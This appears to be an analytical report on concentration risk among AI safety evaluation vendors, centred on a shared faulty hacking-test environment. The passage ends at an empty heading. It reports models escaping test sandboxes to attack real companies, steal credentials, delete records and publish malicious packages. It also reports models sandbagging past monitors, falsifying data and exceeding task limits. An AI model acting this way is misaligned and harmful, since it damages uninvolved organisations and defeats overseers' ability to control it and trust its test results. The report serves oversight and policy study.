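# Concentration risk when AI developers share a few safety evaluation vendors

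## What evaluation vendors do and how sharing them creates risk

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually ask outsiders to test a new model before its release. The outsiders look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens, and try to get round the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing those abilities. Some also check whether the company follows its own safety rules. An organisation that does this work is an evaluation vendor, even if it is a non-profit or charges no fee.

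Developers have few such vendors to choose from, and several vendors serve more than one developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are competitors, but a failure at a vendor they share could hurt all four at once. Bank regulators face the same problem because many banks rent computing and other services from the same few technology firms. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each developed ways to monitor those firms and prepare for losing one. How well their methods would suit AI testing depends on what the evaluation vendors do and how their failures spread.

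### What a developer gets

Most work by outside evaluators consists of capability tests, in which they give the model tasks and score the results. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the most capable models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one without the usual safety restrictions, and let METR read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The unrestricted version matters because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the chain of thought helps testers catch sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it has noticed the test.

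Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The target is a particular safeguard, such as a filter that should block questions about weapons or software that monitors a developer's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming from what it calls expert probing. For GPT-5, it gave biology specialists a version of the model that answers any request, let them try their own scenarios, and asked them to score how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

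Vendors also build test environments. For a hacking test, the vendor sets up a mock computer network that has weaknesses planted in it and is meant to have no route to the real internet. Such environments are expensive to build and run. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that larger security tests use so much computing power that their cost is becoming prohibitive, which gives developers a reason to share one supplier's environment instead of each building their own.

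An audit looks at the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A methodology review is a narrow form of audit. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, its staff retrained a copy to make it as dangerous as they could. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method instead, and changed its procedure in response. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a broader example. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own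 early-warning threshold.

Since the autumn of 2026, some of this work has moved inside the developers' offices. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work within the company and have access to internal systems, documents and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

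One vendor may supply several of these services. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) covers model evaluation, red-teaming, alignment assessments (tests of whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended) and tests of safeguards, all from the same consulting firm. If a developer buys all four from one firm, a weakness in that firm's staff or tools could affect every one.

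### From test result to release

Outside findings inform a release decision but do not determine it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes a two-stage process in which the developer first assesses what the model can do, then whether the safeguards are good enough for a model with those abilities. Outside assessors can contribute to either stage. A mistake in the first stage affects the second, because if a test wrongly places a model below the capability level that calls for strong safeguards, nobody has reason to check whether it has them.

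Developers' own policies let them decide how much outside testing to get. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework, which promises independent evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which both use the phrase "as appropriate". The developer then usually summarises the tests in a system card, the report it publishes alongside a model. Brundage and colleagues note that government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems before release, which the developers then fixed. But outside testing happens late and quickly. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, so a developer that loses its tester or doubts a result has little time to find another tester.

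### Concentration and substitutability

Concentration risk is the danger that many organisations are harmed together because they depend on the same few suppliers. How bad it is depends largely on substitutability, meaning how quickly and completely a customer can replace a supplier. Engineers use a related term, common-cause failure, for one fault that makes several apparently separate safeguards fail at once, as when a flood stops both a power station's main pump and the backup pump beside it.

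Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and ten equal firms score 1,000.

The index does not measure whether one vendor can replace another. It is 2,500 for any market split equally among four vendors. If all four test hacking ability with similar tools and one closes, its clients can move to the other three. But suppose one vendor tests hacking, another tests biology, a third tests deception, and the fourth audits company practice, and every developer buys from all four. If the biology tester closes, every developer loses its biology test, and the other three vendors cannot supply one.

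Evaluation looks more like the specialised market. Buck, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes evaluators who generate facts, for example by running a capability test, from those who analyse evidence that the developer or others have produced. He thinks the two jobs may need very different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both. If he is right, an auditor could not replace a red team at short notice, even if everyone involved were willing.

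Market share is also hard to define for evaluation vendors. METR does not accept funding from AI companies, so its share of developer spending is zero, although several of the largest developers use its work.

### Four ways one vendor can harm several developers

The most obvious risk is that a shared vendor stops working or withdraws. It may run out of money, lose key staff or decide that it no longer wants the job. All its clients then need a replacement at the same time and compete for the same few alternatives. A new vendor can't start immediately, because it has to sign confidentiality terms and the developer may want to vet its staff. Under the agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member in advance. Vendors also can't count on steady funding. When Anthropic announced the Accenture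 partnership, it acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

A shared vendor can also leak the secrets of several clients. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. An intruder who got into the right METR account during those weeks might have reached material from all four rivals. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and rules that limit which employees know what. These rules make a leak less likely, but they don't reduce the amount of confidential material METR holds.

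Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the energy company whose fraud became the standard warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators often depend on developers more for access than for money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the result; some decline the money. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, decides whether to grant its requests for more access, and can ask it to remove non-public information from its report. Such control can greatly affect what the public learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much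 was missing.

If a vendor softens its standards to keep its access, every client's results become less trustworthy, including those of clients who never asked for leniency. But sharing also makes a vendor less dependent on any single client. A vendor with five clients can survive a quarrel with one, provided the other four do not take that developer's side. A vendor can also avoid relying on official relationships with developers. Buck says Redwood does not depend on them much, so losing them would be disappointing but would not threaten the group's existence. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's reading of its own threshold, which is some evidence that a vendor can depend on a developer and still criticize it.

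The remaining danger is an unnoticed flaw in the vendor's method. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need to write more hard tasks. Its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its own choices in analysing the results. METR disclosed both problems, but a flaw that a vendor has not noticed will reach every client without warning. Such a flaw can also be in the vendor's testing setup. In an August 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", a testing company it uses, for letting a Meta model reach the internet during an evaluation and break into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents.

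The whole field shares some blind spots, so hiring more vendors would not fix them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, whereas some of the worst risks arise while the company is using earlier versions internally. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Without good methods, even several vendors may all miss the same risk.

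### Five developers, one fault

To see how sharing an evaluator changes the odds, suppose five developers' models have the same fault, and any evaluator has a 0.1 chance of missing it. In the first case, each developer has its own evaluator and the misses are independent. In the second, all five use the same evaluator, so a miss applies to all of them.

| | Five separate evaluators | One shared evaluator |
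|---|---|---|
| Expected number of misses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all five developers miss the fault | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one developer misses it | 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 | 0.1 |

Suppose five developers are each checking for the same fault, and any evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. The average number of misses is the same whether the developers use separate evaluators or share one. With separate evaluators whose errors are independent, all five developers miss the fault once in 100,000 cases, compared with once in ten when they share one. But sharing also reduces the chance that at least one developer misses the fault, from about 41 per cent to 10.

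Which arrangement is worse depends on how the misses cause harm. If each miss causes separate harm and the harms add up, the two arrangements are equally bad on average. If one evaluator's discovery would alert the other four developers, separate evaluators are far safer, because at least one of them will almost certainly find the fault. This advantage depends on the finder telling the others, which confidentiality terms can prevent. OpenAI's standard contract requires written approval before an assessor publishes, and getting approval may delay a warning until after a rival's release.

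Separate companies are not necessarily independent, either. Suppose that the five evaluators all use the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and that a flaw in it makes them all miss a fault in 2 per cent of cases. Each evaluator might still miss only one fault in ten overall, but all five would miss the same fault about 2,000 times as often as if their errors were fully independent. Readers who saw a different evaluator named on each of five system cards could not tell from the names that the evaluators shared this weakness.

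### What sharing buys

There are good reasons to accept some of this risk. One evaluator that applies the same tests to several developers can produce comparable results, while two evaluators with different tasks and scoring rules may not. Sharing an evaluator doesn't guarantee comparable results, though. Buck says METR's four-company risk report is deliberately very hard to compare across developers. He thinks comparisons help put pressure on companies but can give a company more to lose by sharing private information with the assessor.

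Sharing vendors also builds expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors who work with several companies can recognise patterns, carry good practices from one company to another, and use what they learn from the most advanced systems when they examine weaker ones. Few people can do this work, and spreading them over many small vendors might make each vendor worse. In the five-developer example, if pooling the best people halved the shared evaluator's miss rate to 0.05, the expected number of misses would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But all five developers would still miss the fault once in twenty cases, compared with once in 100,000 cases with separate, weaker evaluators.

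Sharing also limits the number of organisations that hold sensitive access. If five developers each used five different evaluators as a safeguard, there would be 25 relationships to secure, each with its own accounts, devices and people who have seen an unreleased model. With a single shared evaluator, there would be only five. The evaluator can spend more on protecting each one, and it needs to, because a thief could get all five developers' secrets by breaking into that one organisation.

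## How concentrated the evaluation market is

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, is the widest count of who tests AI models. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers themselves ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations it mapped. Outside organisations ran the remaining evaluations, about 166 in total, or slightly more than two per card. The same outside evaluators appear on different developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

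The researchers also tested whether funding was more concentrated than chance alone would produce, since even a random matching of funders to evaluators would give some funders more links than others. It was significantly more concentrated, with a small set of charities, companies and governments appearing repeatedly. Two evaluators that look separate may therefore both shrink if one foundation changes its plans.

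The study could only count what evaluators and funders disclose, and system cards can be vague. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions in its summary that an outside tester, described there only as "a partner", saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. A simple count also gives a short automated quiz the same weight as weeks of red-teaming. It leaves out work published outside system cards, such as METR's risk report on four companies, so it probably understates how much the field relies on METR.

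### Concentration within each field

Hacking tests depend heavily on one company, Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how OpenAI's model performed in simulated network attacks. Irregular is also Anthropic's evaluation partner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, and Meta named it in its August statement. The main alternative is a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Claude Opus 5 on mock networks for Anthropic.

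In biology, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, credits the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with contributing to one biology test.

METR dominates autonomy testing, which measures how much a model can do unsupervised, including AI research. METR concluded from a study of four companies that AI agents inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026).

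More organisations test for deception and other misaligned behaviour, but most of them work with OpenAI. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research found that the model falsified data much less often than its predecessor. AISI found that the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task even when the limits were explicit.

The table lists relationships that developers, evaluators or news outlets described in 2026. The last column gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for each row, treating every entry as an equal share of the market. Where the table shows a dash, outside evaluators may still have tested the developer's models.

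| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Irregular, AISI | Irregular, AISI | – | Irregular | 5,200 |
| Biology | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety | – | – | – | 5,000 |
| Autonomy | METR | METR | METR | METR | 10,000 |
| Deception, alignment and monitoring | Accenture, METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Redwood Research, Transluce, AISI | METR | METR | 2,200 |

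The index across all 21 entries is 2,018, so every field is more concentrated than the market as a whole. The gap is small for deception and alignment, where six of the ten entries are OpenAI's. Google and Meta each have only METR.

These scores are rough. The biology score is based on two entries from a single developer, and a six-day visit counts as much as months of testing. Relationships missing from the data could also raise or lower the scores. If Irregular tests Google's models too, the cyber score rises to about 5,600. A second autonomy tester working with one developer would lower the autonomy score to 6,800. Both scores would still be above the overall figure.

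### Who the evaluators are

METR relies mainly on donations. In August 2026 it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR turns down donations even from AI company employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access that developers would normally charge for. It lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. Because AISI is both a tester and one of METR's funders, a cut to AISI's budget could weaken two of the organisations in the table.

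Apollo Research is younger and more specialised. It started in May 2023 to study AI systems that deceive their users or developers (Apollo Research, 2024), and it now also offers a monitoring product. Transluce is a non-profit that also makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do. Irregular, Goodfire and the smaller EquiStamp are companies. Accenture has many other lines of business, so it could survive losing its evaluation work more easily than the specialists.

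Donations can fall sharply within a year. According to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept working by drawing on its savings, but an organisation without reserves would have had to close. The tax filing gives no reason for the fall, which may only reflect the end of a large grant.

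The same newsletter estimates that one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, directs 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding for AI safety research. That share is a rough guide at best, because the newsletter describes $336 million as the grant-maker's spending on AI safety in one place and as its spending on all causes in another. The field has lost a large donor before, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and about $32 million a year in AI safety grants ended.

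Companies face a different risk, because a developer can buy them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The price is about seventy times what METR raised in its six months of fundraising.

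If the sale had gone ahead, any rival that wanted Goodfire to examine an unreleased model would have had to show the model to an OpenAI subsidiary. Few would agree to that, so for every developer except the buyer, an acquisition would have much the same effect as a closure. A security company would be a less threatening owner, since it does not compete to build the best model, but it could still drop evaluation work that earned too little. Non-profits have no shares to sell, but developers can still hire their staff, and losing five people would quickly affect a team of 25.

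Government institutes also supply evaluations. UK AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers can't buy either institute, and neither needs to win clients. But both depend on governments for their budgets, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that they test models before release because companies allow it. AISI can partly replace Irregular on hacking tests if developers give it access and enough time.

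### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 brought in more evaluators and increased the demands on METR, which had already made two short visits to developers. It carried out an assessment at Anthropic in March, then spent six days at OpenAI with Redwood Research investigating how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved. The investigators had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

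On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people and works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic was also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

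OpenAI followed in November with narrower assignments for four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), they will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their own safeguards, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

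Goodfire's assignment is less independent. The company will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board's safety committee will receive its complete findings.

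METR is the only organisation with an embedded role at both companies. Its six people at Anthropic are equivalent to almost a quarter of its listed technical staff, and it has also tentatively agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff to check even Anthropic properly, and doubts its independence because it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. The $71 million in commitments should help with staffing if METR can find people to hire.

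If METR withdrew, OpenAI could partly replace it with Apollo Research, whose subject overlaps with METR's, and Anthropic could turn to Accenture. But OpenAI has given each assessor access to particular models, records and staff for a particular job, so a replacement would not inherit METR's access. Until OpenAI gave the replacement its own access, no outside assessor would be reviewing that part of the company.

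### Why there are so few evaluators

Evaluators cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of SecureBio wrote that the group wanted to test models for biological risk before release but had to wait for individual companies to arrange it. SecureBio already had the expertise while it waited, and it now works with Anthropic.

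Evaluators who get access often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers share their models voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side." He thinks this is also the root cause of the short testing periods and the expensive benchmarks.

Chan may be right about the time limits, but tests would be expensive even with generous access. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, someone has to write harder tasks, and Irregular's perfect scores for GPT-6 Astra suggest that some hacking tests have reached that point. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, which would require zero-days (software vulnerabilities that nobody has published). Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and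 Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the tests.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that elite evaluators may be paid less than their work is worth to society, and proposes publicly funded institutes to recruit them and pay them properly. The work is also getting harder. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors noticing, so evaluators need to know how tests can mislead as well as how to run them. Anthropic asks for this expertise and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The rule on shares is sensible, but it excludes many former employees, who know the systems best, unless they sell their shares.

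A new firm also has to spend money on security before it can win a client, because a firm that handles unreleased models needs to withstand attacks from its first day. METR disclosed two incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working in the developer's offices avoids some of this risk but exposes evaluators to more trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies vet evaluators and require cooling-off periods. These periods would protect the developer, but they could also stop an experienced evaluator from moving quickly to a rival that had just lost its own evaluator.

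More money would help with most of these problems, but it is hard to find a source that is both reliable and independent. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that a voluntary fund would last only as long as the companies' goodwill. Its example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. A trust separates the board from Meta, but the board still relies on Meta to keep funding the trust. New legal requirements for audits will increase demand, and evaluators may not be able to grow fast enough to meet it.

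### What a developer loses with a vendor

Developers do most of the testing themselves, so losing a vendor arguably removes an independent check but leaves most of the testing in place. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and the Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work. The outside check is also still fairly weak. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 placed the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.

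GPT-5.5 is an example of testing without a proper independent check. OpenAI said that a red-teaming campaign it organised confirmed that the model's final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity attempt to get around its cyber restrictions, but AISI could not properly test that final version. Transformer wrote that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI may well have been right, and if so, the missing check did no harm beyond some loss of public confidence.

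But outsiders also find faults that internal testing has missed. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March.

Internal testing can also depend on vendors. A developer may run a test itself and count it as internal even though an outside company built or helped set up the test environment. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, in a review of its own cybersecurity evaluations, attributed several break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left test systems connected to the internet. If such a supplier closed, some of the developer's in-house tests could stop too.

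## One faulty test environment at four AI developers

In the first seven months of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the real internet from hacking tests that Irregular had built, and broke into the systems of companies uninvolved in the tests. These incidents included the break-ins that Anthropic traced to its misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular says the same fault was behind the incidents at all four developers. That makes this a common-cause failure, although weak oversight by the developers and the behaviour of their models also contributed.

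### What went wrong in the tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides secret information (the "flag") on a mock company network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Developers turn off or reduce the model's usual cyber safeguards for these tests, so only the test environment keeps the model away from real targets.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The test machines could reach the internet, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this. OpenAI (2026) also described a model that had been told there was no internet connection when there was one.

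One exercise also pointed models towards a real victim. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes it as a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized firm. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the firm that happened to match a real web domain. The instructions gave the model this name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Most runs stayed at those addresses, but in a few, often after hundreds of steps, the model went to the real site and attacked it. Models from several of Irregular's clients did this.

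The most serious case at Anthropic came from this kind of name clash. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Two other Claude models broke into real companies' systems without a name clash. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application.

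The other developers have published less. OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in a real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in two others. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information and changed a website's database, according to *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes).

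### How the fault came to light

Anthropic found the fault because of an unrelated incident. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face. To find out whether Claude had done anything similar, Anthropic began reviewing the 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet on July 23. It saw signs of trouble that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs.

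On Monday, July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations its models had broken into. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular then warned its other clients. OpenAI heard on July 29, and Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers by the end of the month. Companies that serve American banks have a legal duty to warn those banks about serious incidents, but Irregular's clients seem to have relied on its contracts and goodwill.

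| Developer | When the tests ran | How it found out | When it went public | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own reviews | July 30; fourth incident on September 9 | 4 |
| OpenAI | No date given | Notice from Irregular | August 4 | 1 |
| Meta | Early July | Notice from Irregular | August 5 | 1 |
| Google | May | Notice from Irregular | September 18 | 3 |

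Press accounts disagree about when the tests took place. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) puts the incidents in May, but that date fits only Google's. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents was in April, and EconoTimes dates Meta's to early July. The January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, extends the period to about six months, so the connection either stayed open throughout or opened more than once. Irregular's account gives no dates that would settle this.

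Anthropic missed the January incident when it searched the transcripts in July because the AI agents it used overlooked a set of runs. It found those runs in August while gathering material for METR, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts from across the company. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look, and the search found no other incidents of similar severity.

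The nine incidents in the table are therefore best read as a minimum. Anthropic needed two searches to find all of its own incidents, and OpenAI based its account of the damage on Irregular's investigation. The number of victims can't be inferred from the number of incidents, because some incidents affected several organisations and models from different developers attacked the same website.

### Why neither the vendor nor its clients noticed

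Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually at a late stage. Because the model is supposed to attack something in a hacking test, the logs are full of activity that looks like an attack, and ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly all of it.

This is a reasonable explanation for missing the break-ins, but not for missing the open connection. The connection was there whether or not a model used it, so trying to reach an outside address before each test would have revealed it. Anthropic lists such checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, made a similar complaint in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before it began selling tests.

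But some of those involved may not have expected the connection to be closed. Irregular sometimes gives models controlled internet access on purpose, since real attackers have it. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left room for different assumptions about tests that normally used the internet. Anthropic calls the cause a misunderstanding, whereas Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. If the two sides did have different assumptions, a check might have shown the open connection that Irregular's engineers expected, and nobody would have raised an alarm. To recognize the mistake, the engineers would also have needed a written specification to compare the result with. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that it sees unclear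 assumptions as part of the problem.

Tight deadlines may have made the problem worse. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure when he discussed the error in November. Irregular is responsible for its own setup, but the deadlines presumably come from its clients' release schedules.

The clients also had chances to notice. Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to stop them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent months improving security and monitoring elsewhere, but that work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

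### Four announcements about one fault

Each developer announced only its own part, so the public learned about the shared fault gradually. On August 7, after three developers had made announcements, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. Its spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

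Irregular published its account later in August, writing that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Google confirmed its three incidents on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, and Irregular then acknowledged that they came from the same problem. Since Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, it presumably knew about Google when it wrote the August account. Confidentiality terms may have prevented it from naming a client, but it could have avoided implying that every affected client had commented.

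The August account also attributed the cases to a single evaluation scenario and described them as "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic found that each of its first three incidents came from a different fictional scenario, and that only one involved the name clash. All three involved the open connection, so disabling one scenario would not have been enough. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that several incidents can share a root cause without being one incident. He also noted that Irregular's assurance that no customer data had leaked covered only the AI developers, not the companies their models had attacked.

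One client found the problem and the vendor told the others, but the piecemeal announcements made these events easy to misread. In *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026), Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that three developers finding the same problem at once meant either a stunt or poor attention during testing. The vendor's notice to its clients is a simpler explanation for the timing, but the other developers had not found the problem themselves, which partly supports Goller's second suggestion.

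Officials also had to gather the details piece by piece. On August 7, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions, including how Irregular's environment was meant to isolate the model and what the misconfiguration was. Irregular was better placed to answer those questions because Meta could speak only about its own tests. Blunt Rochester also called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

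### The effect on testing

The failure quickly reduced outside testing. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, and Anthropic paused all external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, including those by testers unconnected to the fault. Anthropic also briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations. By August 31 the external tests had resumed under new conditions.

The UK AI Security Institute, the obvious substitute for Irregular, was not fully available after an incident of its own in late July, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions outside a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could work as real attackers do, and its mistakes were in how it limited and monitored that access, whereas Irregular's clients had told their models that they had no internet access.

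The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response and was not ready to resume most of its evaluation work until around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So for part of the summer, Anthropic was sending no unreleased models to outside hacking testers, and the main public alternative to Irregular had stopped its riskiest tests. The two failures were separate but affected the same developers.

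Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would continue working with Irregular, and puts the company's staff at about 35. The two developers may have been satisfied with the repairs, or they may have had no other vendor for the same work. Their statements don't show which, but a customer with several good alternatives could have left more easily, at least until the audit was over.

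### How far the models were to blame

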